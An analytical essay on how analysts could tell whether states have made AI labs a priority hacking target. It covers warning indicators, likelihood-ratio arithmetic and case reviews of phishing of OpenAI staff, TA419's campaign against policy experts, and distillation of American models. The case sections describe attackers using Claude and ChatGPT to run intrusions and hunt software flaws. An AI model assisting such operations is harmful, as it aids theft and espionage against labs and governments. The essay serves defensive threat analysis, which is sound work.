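Around 1948, American intelligence agencies began listing the steps that the Soviet Union would probably take before starting a war. Cynthia Grabo, an analyst at the US National Indications Center, devoted a chapter to such lists in *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (1972). Warning analysts call a step they expect an *indicator*, and evidence that someone has taken it an *indication*. For example, calling up reservists is an indicator, and a report that reservists in one district have received call-up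 papers is an indication. Writing the list in advance makes it harder for analysts to decide afterwards that whatever happened was ominous.

A good indicator has a high likelihood ratio, which Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) calls high diagnosticity. A large build-up of troops qualifies because governments seldom pay for one without at least considering an attack. The nearest equivalent in hacking is using up a lot of something scarce, such as skilled people's time or agents' cover.

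The signals should distinguish priority from routine interest, since few people would claim that states have no interest in AI labs. A single break-in at a lab is a poor indicator of priority because it is fairly likely in either case.

Even good indicators can't predict a particular theft. Wirtz, a scholar of intelligence, argues that they show a change in an opponent's posture, which means that dangerous activity has become more likely, but that politicians and the public have come to expect the date and place of an attack. An analyst might be able to tell the labs that a state has made them a higher priority, but probably not which lab its hackers will break into or when.

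### Eight signals

In this table, a strong signal is at least five times as likely if labs are a priority target as it is if they are only of routine interest. A moderate signal is two to five times as likely, and a weak one is less than twice as likely. Nobody has measured these ratios, so the ratings are judgements.

| Signal | Aim it points to | Innocent explanation | Who could see it | Strength |
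|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several groups with different usual targets turn to AI labs | Depends on whom they attack | They want data about the labs' customers, or one team has several labels | Security and email companies, governments | Strong |
| Hackers approach staff with access to weights or training code | Weights or methods | Criminals also look for powerful accounts | The staff, the lab's security team | Moderate, or strong if they approach few other employees |
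| Hackers return after the lab evicts them | Whatever they looked at the first time | The clean-up missed something and they never left | The lab and its investigators | Moderate |
| Hackers use a scarce, unknown software flaw on a lab or supplier | Weights or methods | They used it on thousands of other organisations too | Investigators, the software's maker | Strong if they used it on almost nobody else, otherwise weak |
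| Hackers attack cloud, chip or data-centre suppliers | Weights or disruption | They want chip designs or another customer's data | The suppliers | Weak, or moderate if they search for a lab's systems |
| Someone tries to recruit a lab's employees as spies | Methods or weights | A competitor is hiring | Employees, counterintelligence services | Strong if there is a clear link to a state, otherwise weak |
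| A government publishes a technology wish list | Methods | Nearly every government wants better AI | Anyone | Weak |
| Officials warn that a state is targeting labs | Depends on the warning | The warning supports a trade dispute or a proposed law | Anyone | Moderate, but late |

When several hacking groups converge on AI labs, that is a strong signal, because a single contractor's bad guess can't explain it. Analysts could still misread it. Labs hold their customers' conversations, so a group that wants to watch dissidents or diplomats might break into a lab for its customer data, as other groups have done with airlines and telephone companies. Several freelancers may also read the same news and guess that AI secrets will sell.

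The fewer employees who have access to what hackers want, the more an analyst can learn from which employees the hackers contact. Suppose that 30 of a lab's 3,000 employees can access the model weights, and that hackers email ten employees, three of whom are among the 30. If the hackers had picked names at random, the chance of reaching at least three of the 30 would be about 1 in 10,000. But if 1,000 employees know the lab's research methods, ten random emails would reach at least three of them about 70 per cent of the time. The list of recipients would therefore reveal an attempt to steal the weights much more clearly than an attempt to steal the methods. The hackers could still be criminals, who also look for engineers with powerful accounts.

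An unknown flaw is a good signal only if the state has something to lose by using it. RAND, a US research organisation, warns in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) against judging an attack by the full price of developing its tools, because states reuse them. An intelligence service that has already paid $500,000 for a flaw in a web browser can use it again at little extra cost. But each use risks discovery, after which the browser's maker will fix the flaw and every other operation that depends on it will suffer. If the service takes that risk to attack an AI lab, that suggests the lab is important to it.

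Riley (2026) reports in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* that Anthropic, an AI company, believes one person can now run hacking campaigns that once required a state. If so, a sophisticated attack on a lab is weaker evidence of government involvement than it was a few years ago. If AI also makes unknown flaws easier to find, the fourth signal in the table will weaken too.

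Attacks on suppliers are hard to interpret because a cloud company has many thousands of customers, and chip companies have been targets in their own right for years. The hackers' actions once inside can help show whether they were after an AI lab. For example, copying the floor plan of a data centre that one lab rents is much better evidence of this than copying the supplier's whole customer database.

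Hacking records may contain no trace of recruitment, which could be the most important route to a lab's secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, and those at the workshop consistently put human intelligence at the top of their concerns. It includes bribery, extortion, seduction, getting an agent hired, and *elicitation*, which is drawing out a secret in what seems to be an ordinary conversation. Some of a lab's most valuable methods are short enough to explain at a party, and a researcher who does so may not realise they were targeted, let alone report it.

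A state's published wish lists are weak evidence that AI labs have become a priority target, as China's Five-Year Plan was in the case of APT1. A leaked list that covered AI labs as specifically as the leaked Soviet lists covered their targets would be stronger evidence than everything else in the table.

### Combining the signals

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a certain state has made AI labs a priority target. Three pieces of news then arrive:

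- A group that usually spies on telephone companies has emailed engineers who can reach a lab's weights. The analyst puts the probability of seeing this at 0.4 if labs are a priority and 0.1 if they aren't, a ratio of 4.
- Hackers have returned to the lab's cloud supplier a month after the supplier threw them out. The probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, a ratio of 3.
- The state has published a technology plan that mentions advanced AI models. The probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, a ratio of 1.2.

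If the three are independent, the analyst can multiply:

odds = 1/9 × 4 × 3 × 1.2 = 1.6

That is a probability of about 62 per cent.

Investigators then find that the emails and the return to the supplier came through the same rented servers. The group had lost its way into the lab's systems and was trying the engineers and the supplier at the same time. The analyst has been counting one operation twice. Counting it once, with a ratio of 4, gives:

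odds = 1/9 × 4 × 1.2 = 0.53

The analyst had thought that labs were probably a priority target, but now puts the probability at about 35 per cent.

Counting the operation once may be a little too strict, since a group that tries two routes at once is more determined than one that tries a single route. If the return to the supplier is still 1.5 times as likely under the priority hypothesis given the emails, the result is 44 per cent. The starting estimate matters even more. With the stricter count, an analyst who started at 3 per cent would end at 13 per cent, and one who started at 30 per cent would end at 67 per cent.

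The calculation should also include signals that did not appear. Suppose four other labs search their records for the same group and find nothing, and the analyst thinks this is 0.7 times as likely if labs in general are a priority as if they are not. The probability that they are a priority then falls from 35 to 27 per cent. An analyst who includes only the signals that appeared will nearly always overestimate this probability.

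### Signals that come early and signals that come late

Jablonski (2019), in slides for an actuarial seminar, grades indicators by how much notice they give as well as by how well they distinguish one explanation from another. More than six months' notice allows a planned response, while one to three months allows only a quick one. By this standard, the signals in the table are poorly suited to defenders, because those that give more notice tend to be weaker evidence. A published plan may come years before a theft, but it is weak evidence. Attacks on suppliers and approaches to staff can come weeks or months before anything is lost, but they are only moderately informative until someone works out what the hackers wanted. The return of evicted hackers is better evidence, but it comes only after they have already broken in once.

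Some signals come only after the theft. Terabytes leaving a data centre would be hard to explain innocently, but by the time anyone notices, the thief may have a copy. A stolen method might show up in a rival's next model, though the rival could have discovered it independently.

Official warnings also tend to come late, as they did in the pandemic. The warning about distillation took even longer. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese AI companies of large-scale distillation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said it had been going on since at least late 2024, some 20 months earlier.

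The agencies wrote in their warning that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". A government can know about something it didn't order, so the warning is much better evidence of what Chinese companies want than of the state's intelligence priorities. Some of its dates are also doubtful, since it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025.

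A late signal can still improve an estimate. If a lab learns in December that someone approached its engineers in March, it has evidence of the state's interests in March, and other labs can check their records for that month. But a drop in signals isn't always reassuring. Before some military attacks, the indications stopped in the last week or two because the preparations were complete. Similarly, hackers who have obtained a working password can stop sending deceptive emails.

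Some defences may take too long to build for labs to wait for better evidence. Resetting passwords takes a day, but RAND thought that some of the measures needed against the most capable states might take years. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, argues that military leaders should make plans that work with ambiguous warning, and the argument applies well to labs. Suppose an isolated network for the weights costs $40 million, and would save a lab $500 million on average if the lab were a priority target and nothing otherwise. The network is worth building if the probability that the lab is a priority target is above 8 per cent. The lab in the invented case should therefore have started building before the first signal arrived, when the probability was 10 per cent.

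Someone also has to act on the estimate. Proctor (2024) defines warning partly as a communication meant to persuade decision-makers and prompt a decision. A lab could agree in advance, for instance, that its security chief may restrict access to the weights once the estimate passes 30 per cent. Without such an agreement, the analyst's estimate of 35 per cent may lead to discussion but no action.

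### What labs would have to share

Most of the better signals are visible only to the organisation under attack, and each organisation sees too few of them to notice a pattern. Suppose five labs each see an average of one suspicious approach every two months to staff who can access their model weights. Then, in one month, each lab sees two. This is unremarkable for a single lab, because it would happen by chance in about 9 per cent of months. But together the labs would normally see 2.5 approaches a month, and they have seen ten. If the approaches are independent, the chance of seeing ten or more in a month at the normal rate is about 1 in 3,600.

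Attacks on the five labs might not be independent. A criminal who had bought the attendance list of an AI conference could write to engineers at all five in the same week. To distinguish this from state interest, the labs would have to compare technical details, such as web addresses and malicious programs, as well as counts. The same details would show whether two labs were describing one operation. Counting one operation twice is the error that turned 35 per cent into 62 in the invented case.

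A useful shared record would include:

- failed attempts as well as successful ones, with the date of each attempt and not only the date someone found it
- the recipients' type of access, without their names, because a list of people who can reach the weights would itself be worth stealing
- whether the hackers had been evicted before, and whether they came back by a new route
- what they searched for or copied
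- how many employees and systems the lab was watching, and whether it had looked for a particular group and found nothing.

Labs have reasons to keep these records private. They compete for customers and staff, and a report of a break-in may alarm investors or reveal what a lab is working on. An industry body or government agency could reduce the problem by matching records across labs without showing one lab's entries to another.

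Cloud companies and resellers would have to take part too. The NSA, CISA and FBI found that the Chinese companies had spread their distillation across several providers and routes so that no single provider would see the whole campaign. They recommended comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access to several models. Email companies would also be useful because they can see whether a group has switched to labs from other targets, while a lab can see only that the group is now targeting it.

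### Attackers who may leave no signal

RAND sorts attacks into five tiers by the resources behind them. The figures are rough upper limits for a single operation:

| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for easy victims |
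| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicate (the tier also includes insiders) |
| 4 | 100, in several professions | A year | $10 million | Leading state group |
| 5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation |

The tier of an operation against an AI lab would help show how high a priority the lab was. The most capable states can each run more than 100 operations a year at tier 4, the second-highest tier, so one against a lab would put it among the state's hundred or so main targets. That is a high ranking but not an exceptional one. States run only a handful of operations at tier 5, the highest. At the upper limit of each tier, a tier 5 operation costs as much as a hundred tier 4 operations, so a government that chose a lab for one would be giving up a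 great deal of other spying.

Outsiders are least likely to see tier 5 operations. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that counting only detected attacks underestimates how often advanced ones happen. The experts can't show their evidence, but they had seen classified cases, and there is no obvious reason to think they are wrong.

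RAND also says that most such attackers go unnoticed for years, but the support for this is weaker. It cites a study of how long unknown software flaws survive, not how long intruders go undetected. In the espionage that Mandiant detected, the median time before detection was only about four months. RAND's experts also disagreed much more about the top two tiers than about the lower three. Some thought the defences designed for tier 3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a tier 5 operation.

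The leading labs do not seem ready for the top two of RAND's five tiers of attacker, each of which has a matching security level. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, described the same report as placing both below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But in August Anthropic had described state attackers who use new chains of unknown flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no other leading developer could stop them either.

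A lab at level 3 would still have some chance of noticing a state's hackers, because RAND's requirements for that level include automatic searches for unusual activity and decoy systems that only an intruder would touch. Suppose a tier 5 operation would produce a signal within a year 20 per cent of the time, and that a false alarm would occur 5 per cent of the time if there were no operation. A year without a signal would then lower the estimated probability of an operation only from 10 per cent to about 9.

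The signals in the table are therefore much better at revealing contractors and ordinary state groups than at revealing the operations that would do the most harm. A state could use both at once, with contractors emailing engineers while a more skilled team works undetected. Analysts who detect only the contractors may correctly conclude that labs have become a priority target but badly underestimate how much the state is spending to hack them.

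## What does the record to late 2026 show about AI labs as targets?

In 2024 a Chinese-speaking group tried to take over the computers of people at OpenAI, and in 2026 another group linked to China tried to read the email of American AI policy experts. US agencies also accuse Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. These cases are fairly good evidence that someone in China wants to follow US AI policy. They are weaker evidence that Beijing has made the labs a priority target, because only in the 2024 case did the group try to hack a leading lab's staff.

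| First known date | Who was approached or hacked | Suspected culprit | Aim it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | A British company using AI against cancer | Two Chinese hackers with ties to the Ministry of State Security | Research methods, doubtfully |
| May 2024 | Fewer than ten people connected with OpenAI | A Chinese-speaking group | Research methods |
| Late 2024 | American AI models, through customer accounts | Chinese AI companies | Use of a lab's systems |
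| February 2026 | An AI policy analyst at a US think tank | TA419, linked to China | Policy |
| July 2026 | Fewer than ten AI policy experts | TA419 | Policy |

### The British AI firm

US prosecutors accused Li Xiaoyu of probing vaccine companies in early 2020, and he allegedly broke into the British company's network that April. He and his partner, Dong Jiazhi, sometimes hacked for their own profit, so he may not have been acting on orders.

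If Li wanted the company's software, the case fits the second of the four aims, learning research methods. But the company was as much a medical business as an AI developer, and Li had been looking at medical firms for years. He may have wanted its cancer data, or anything else he could sell. According to Nation Thailand's *U.S. accuses China of sponsoring criminal hackers targeting covid-19 vaccine research* (2020), the pair mostly got in through publicly known flaws in common web server software, so Li may have picked the company partly because it had not installed a patch.

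John Demers, then head of the US Justice Department's National Security Division, said that Li and Dong's thefts covered eight of the ten sectors in Made in China 2025, Beijing's ten-year programme for advanced industries, and he took this as evidence of a plan. It is no better evidence than the match between APT1's victims and the Five-Year Plan. Li and Dong allegedly hacked hundreds of organisations, and they began in 2009, six years before Beijing published the programme. If only 1 per cent of the organisations within their reach were AI companies, 300 victims chosen at random would include at least one AI company about 95 per cent of the time. An analyst should therefore have learned almost nothing from this case about China's interest in AI.

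### The emails to OpenAI's staff

In May 2024, someone posing as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem wrote to fewer than ten people and attached a file called "some problems.zip". Anyone who opened its contents would have installed SugarGh0st, a program that lets hackers control a computer, record what the user types and copy files. Proofpoint's *Security Brief* reported that all the recipients seemed to have a direct connection to one leading American AI organisation, which it did not name.

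OpenAI identified itself five months later. Its report *SweetSpecter* (2024), named after the group OpenAI blamed, describes emails with the same attachment sent to the work and personal addresses of a few employees. OpenAI had learned of the emails from what it called a credible source. It found that its existing defences had kept them out of the employees' work accounts, but did not say what happened to those sent to personal addresses, which a company's filters don't normally protect.

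Proofpoint thought the hackers were probably after unpublished information about generative AI. It based this on the recipients' expertise, how few recipients there were, the AI tool mentioned in the email, the hackers' interest in a particular piece of software, and their request to be put in touch with "technical personnel".

The request for technical staff is a more useful clue than the mention of ChatGPT, which adds nothing once the analyst knows that the recipients worked for OpenAI. Someone posing as a customer with a fault would naturally ask for an engineer, but hackers interested in OpenAI's views on regulation would have had little reason to pose as that customer. The request therefore counts against the policy aim, but it does not show whether the hackers wanted methods, model weights or users' conversations.

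Neither company published the recipients' jobs, which could help settle this, especially if several recipients had access to the weights. Proofpoint noted that almost all the addresses in the group's campaigns appeared to be publicly available, so the hackers may simply have written to the technical people who were easiest to find.

#### The date of the emails

Proofpoint also noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May 2024 about American plans to limit China's access to generative AI. It suggested that if China expected to lose access to the technology, its hackers might target the people who had it, but said it could not tie the campaign with high confidence to a specific state objective.

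The news story is unlikely to have set off the campaign. Proofpoint first saw the malicious file on 8 May itself, so the hackers would have had to read the story, write the email and prepare the attachment within hours. Cisco Talos found that the web address used to control the malware had existed since March, and that computers had been looking it up in April. The address was all-purpose, so the hackers may have set it up for other victims, but at least part of the preparation came before the news.

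Beijing could have known about the American plans earlier, and the US had already restricted exports of advanced chips in 2022. But with so many possible triggers, a match in dates is weak evidence. If stories about new limits on China's access to AI appeared at random about once a fortnight, an unrelated campaign would have a 39 per cent chance of starting within three days of one.

#### A new target for an old group

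The group's earlier targets are better evidence that something had changed. Talos had followed hackers using SugarGh0st since August 2023, first against Uzbekistan and South Korea. By 2024 it thought their targets might include the foreign ministries of Angola, India, Kazakhstan, Latvia and Turkmenistan, as well as the Saudi embassy in Abu Dhabi. Talos had only low confidence in this list because it inferred the targets from decoy documents. Proofpoint had seen only a handful of SugarGh0st campaigns, whose recipients included a US telecommunications company, an international media organisation and a South Asian government body.

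Talos calls the hackers SneakyChef. Its evidence and Proofpoint's both include the same malware and two of the same web addresses, so the two companies were probably watching the same team, or at least teams with a common supplier. Talos had medium confidence that the hackers spoke Chinese. Proofpoint agreed about the language but had nothing further to strengthen the attribution, and language alone doesn't show that the hackers worked for the Chinese state.

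OpenAI could also see some of the group's other work because the hackers were using ChatGPT. They used accounts that shared the campaign's infrastructure to ask which subjects would interest government employees, how to vary a job recruitment message, and how to exploit the systems of a well-known car manufacturer. OpenAI said the group had been sending deceptive emails to governments around the world at the same time as it was targeting OpenAI's staff.

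The hackers therefore seem to have added an AI lab to a varied workload, much as Li added vaccine companies to his. They could have been a government unit with several requirements or a contractor with several customers. Suppose an analyst had put the chance that China had a requirement for the labs' research methods at 20 per cent, and thought the emails twice as likely to come to light if China had that requirement as if it didn't. The emails would then raise the estimate to 33 per cent. The analyst could reasonably raise it further if the same hackers had come back to OpenAI after failing, but OpenAI described no second attempt in its October account.

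### TA419 and the policy experts

Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), published on 1 October, concerns people who write about AI and advise on it. *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as the first public report on the hacking group TA419. Since at least April 2025, the group had been trying to steal passwords from people at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan.

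The organisations the group imitated reflect its older interests. *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) lists web addresses resembling those of the Heritage Foundation, the World Economic Forum and the Japan-Taiwan Exchange Association. *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) reports that the group also imitated the office of Japan's defence minister.

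The first known approach about AI came in February 2026. The hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an AI policy analyst at a US think tank for feedback on the military's use of Claude, the company's AI model. The subject was highly controversial at the time, so an analyst in the field could easily have expected such a request.

On 8 July the group began posing as Lynne Parker, a former deputy head of the White House's science and technology office. Later it posed as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. It invited some recipients to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" and others to contribute to an invented Senate Foreign Relations Committee report on AI export controls.

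The hackers didn't ask for a password in their first messages. They sent a link only to people who replied, and it led to a fake Microsoft sign-in page. The page passed the victim's details to Microsoft as the victim typed them, so the hackers could take over the account even if it required a one-time code.

Proofpoint counted fewer than ten recipients at a handful of organisations and declined to name them. Reuters found one, Alex Engler, a former White House official who runs a centre on media, technology and democracy at the University of Pennsylvania. In the Reuters story, carried by AsiaOne as *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), Engler recalled that the email "felt slightly, nebulously off". He asked others in the field and realised the sender was an impostor. Parker knew of two people, including Engler, who had received messages in her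 name in early July. Proofpoint did not say whether the hackers got into anyone's account.

#### What the recipients suggest

Proofpoint concluded that the hackers were interested in US policymaking "rather than technology theft alone". It thought the campaigns probably helped Chinese intelligence follow how American AI policy was developing. The recipients' work supports this reading, since they dealt with AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. Their mailboxes might hold draft rules or letters from officials, but were unlikely to hold the training code of a leading model. Proofpoint's wording doesn't rule out technology theft as a further aim, but nothing known about the recipients points to it.

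Anthropic appears in this case only because the hackers used its name. The recipient of the February email worked at a think tank, but someone who classified the email by its supposed sender would have recorded an attack on an AI lab. The headline of Greig's article refers to hackers "targeting AI firms", but the people he describes worked for universities, think tanks and law firms, so an analyst who counted cases from headlines would have recorded the wrong aim for TA419.

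The attribution is partly circular. AsiaOne reports that Proofpoint linked TA419 to China by its malware, its infrastructure and its choice of targets, which matched Chinese intelligence priorities. Before using the recipients as evidence of those priorities, an analyst would have to ask how strong the attribution is on malware and infrastructure alone. Otto notes that Proofpoint did not directly link the activity to the Chinese government.

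Suppose the attribution to China doesn't rely on who was targeted, and an analyst already sees a 60 per cent chance that China has an intelligence requirement about US AI policy. The probability of the emails coming to light might be 0.3 if it does, and still 0.1 if it doesn't, because a group that spies on foreign policy specialists will end up targeting some who work on AI. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which raises the estimate to 82 per cent. The estimated chance that China is trying to steal model weights should hardly change, since the emails are about as likely either way.

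China's dependence on American chips made its interest in American AI policy easy to predict. The emails also show that someone thought the subject was worth a hacking group's time. The group had to carry on a conversation with each target, though AI models can now write much of it, and built its fake sign-in page by adding to a free tool. This took more effort than a mass mailing, but a small contractor could easily have done it.

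#### Extension or retasking?

Proofpoint saw the AI campaigns as an extension of TA419's existing work on defence, national security, energy and foreign policy. That seems right, because export controls on AI chips are already a matter of national security, and the group would not have needed a new order to write to people who study them. The ten months between the group's first known activity and its first known email about AI can't be read as a retasking lag, because nobody knows what event, if any, prompted the change. The lag would be 40 months if measured from the American chip controls of October 2022, but only days or weeks if measured from the dispute over Claude's military use.

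It is also hard to tell whether the interest grew. There is one known email from February and several from July, but the July emails came in a single burst under two borrowed names. Proofpoint may also have found the February email only when it searched its records after July.

TA419 and the group that wrote to OpenAI usually have different targets, but both turned to AI. TA419 wrote to policy experts and only the other group wrote to lab staff, so the two cases do not yet show several groups converging on labs, which would be a strong signal.

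TA419's campaign was small by the standards of Chinese political espionage. In the same week, Talos described another Chinese operation that had hit or targeted 16 organisations, mostly governments, in eight Asian countries since September 2025. Greig reports that it had compromised about 350 computers. Talos was counting compromised computers and Proofpoint was counting people who had received emails, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, anyone ranking China's priorities by visible hacking in 2026 would put Asian governments far above American AI experts.

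### Distillation by Chinese companies

The American accusation of September 2026 is a different kind of evidence, because distillation needs no break-in and the accused are companies. The NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, the pieces of words that AI models read and write, from American models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies also said that distillation had gone from a supplement to the core of the companies' development strategy.

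The material the companies collected indicates that they wanted it to build competing products. According to the agencies, Alibaba was improving its models at software engineering and customer service dialogue, and DeepSeek's interests included legal work and creative writing. Moonshot allegedly used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. A spy agency might benefit from a stronger Chinese AI industry, but it would have no particular need for models that are better at customer service dialogue.

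Anthropic published its own figures two days after the agencies. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic said seven Chinese labs had been distilling its models since February. The largest operation, by people affiliated with Alibaba, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged about one exchange every 100 seconds, around the clock. Anthropic's list included Xiaomi, which the agencies had not named.

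Such volumes show strong demand for the labs' work, and distillation fits the fourth aim, using a lab's systems. It is less clear whose demand it was. The agencies alleged only that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", whereas prosecutors in the case of Xu Zewei allege that an official gave orders.

The government's awareness of the distillation is only weak evidence that it ordered it. If it had given the order, it would certainly have known. If it hadn't, it would probably have known anyway, say with probability 0.7, because some of the country's best-known AI companies were involved. These rough numbers give a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. Even if the agencies were certainly right that the government knew, an analyst who started with a 20 per cent chance of an order would end at 26 per cent.

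Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had been silently forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and returning its answers as their own. The forwarded material included surveillance footage of a person, from a user Anthropic considered probably affiliated with the Chinese army. The user may not have known that the request would leave China, so Anthropic's records could easily mislead an analyst into thinking the army was using Claude. The case is better evidence of how the army uses Chinese AI than of what it wants from American labs.

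#### China's answer

Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, responded on 9 September. She told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's AI progress to the country's own strength, as ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports.

The same day, a commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) called the accusations groundless, but also described distillation as a common and neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry accused Washington of trying to preserve a monopoly on computing power, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

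Much of the commerce ministry's reply defends distillation instead of denying it, whereas China flatly denies hacking. This makes it more believable that the distillation happened, but not that the state ordered it, because most governments would defend their leading companies against foreign sanctions whether or not the companies had acted on orders.

Both sides also had reasons to speak up when they did. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet later that month, with AI likely on the agenda. On the day the agencies published their accusation, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". The timing doesn't make the accusation false, and Anthropic's account counts supported it. But the public can't check the evidence behind the wording about government awareness.

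### Hackers as the labs' customers

Some state hackers use AI labs' products without showing any interest in the labs' secrets. In October 2024, when OpenAI described the phishing emails sent to its staff, it also said that it had removed accounts linked to Iran and China whose owners used its models for coding help and research (Fiegerman 2024, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*). An Iranian hacker's use of ChatGPT to correct code fits the fourth aim in the narrowest sense, but an analyst should not count it as evidence that Iran has a requirement to spy on OpenAI.

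In a more complicated Russian case from 2026, a hacker used one company's AI to steal another's. Anthropic described a user called "JackPoterz", whose behaviour resembled that of Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29. With Claude's help, the hacker attacked more than 20 government and defence organisations in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The hacker also copied whole mailboxes from makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone vision system, then over the following days worked out how the system was built and found details of an unannounced product.

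The other victims, among them military intelligence bodies and diplomatic organisations, point to the war in Ukraine and suggest that Russia was interested in weapons rather than in AI generally. Drone vision software is a form of AI, so a list of AI thefts could reasonably include the case, but an analyst who filed it under "AI" would infer the broader interest. The case provides very little evidence about whether Russia wants the methods or weights of companies like Anthropic.

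Anthropic's findings also weaken one possible signal of a state's interest in labs, the use of a scarce, unknown software flaw against them. The company described an operation, partly the work of undergraduates at a Chinese university, that used Claude to search for flaws in network equipment around the clock. One line of work produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. Some may not have been real or useful, but if students can find flaws at anything like that rate, a hacker who uses one against a lab gives up much less than before.

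Hostile interest in AI companies can also take the form of propaganda. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert campaign of Chinese origin that criticised OpenAI and the construction of American data centres, playing on local worries about energy prices. OpenAI found no sign that the campaign had spread beyond its own accounts. The operators may have wanted to slow construction, which comes close to the disruption described in the fourth aim, or only to add to an existing American debate. They weren't trying to learn anything from OpenAI, so the campaign is not evidence of an intelligence requirement.

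### Employees, real and fake

In March 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets for a Chinese firm. The alleged theft fits the aim of learning research methods, but the alleged beneficiary was a company, so the state's role is uncertain, as it is with distillation.

Large numbers of North Koreans have been using false identities to get jobs at American companies, usually as remote programmers. A programmer inside an AI lab could be an ideal spy. Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024) says the scheme as a whole is meant both to earn money for the regime and to collect companies' secrets.

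Most of the figures suggest a financial motive. Fortune (2025) reports an estimate by US agencies that the scheme had brought in hundreds of millions of dollars a year since 2018, which helped pay for weapons programmes. In April 2026 a judge in Massachusetts sentenced Kejia Wang, of New Jersey, to nine years in prison for running one of the networks that placed the workers. According to Fortune (2026), the network stole the identities of more than 80 Americans and placed workers at more than 100 companies, which paid over $5 million in salaries over three years, an average of about $50,000 a company. Placing workers at so many companies looks more like a way to collect wages than a search for particular secrets.

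Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025) reports that Google, a leading AI developer, told reporters in May 2025 that it had seen North Koreans among its job applicants. But the nine security officials Axios interviewed said that every Fortune 500 company they had encountered had hired a North Korean by mistake. Even KnowBe4, which trains other companies in security, had hired one. If Google had a 95 per cent chance of attracting such applicants without North Korea having any special interest in AI, the likelihood ratio in favour of such an interest is at most about 1.05.

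Both motives can apply at once, since a worker hired for the salary can copy files with little extra effort if someone asks for them later. To tell the motives apart, a lab would have to look at which jobs the applicants sought and what they opened once inside. Money would not easily explain applicants who turned down better-paid work elsewhere for a job near the training code, or a programmer who kept searching for research documents unrelated to the job.
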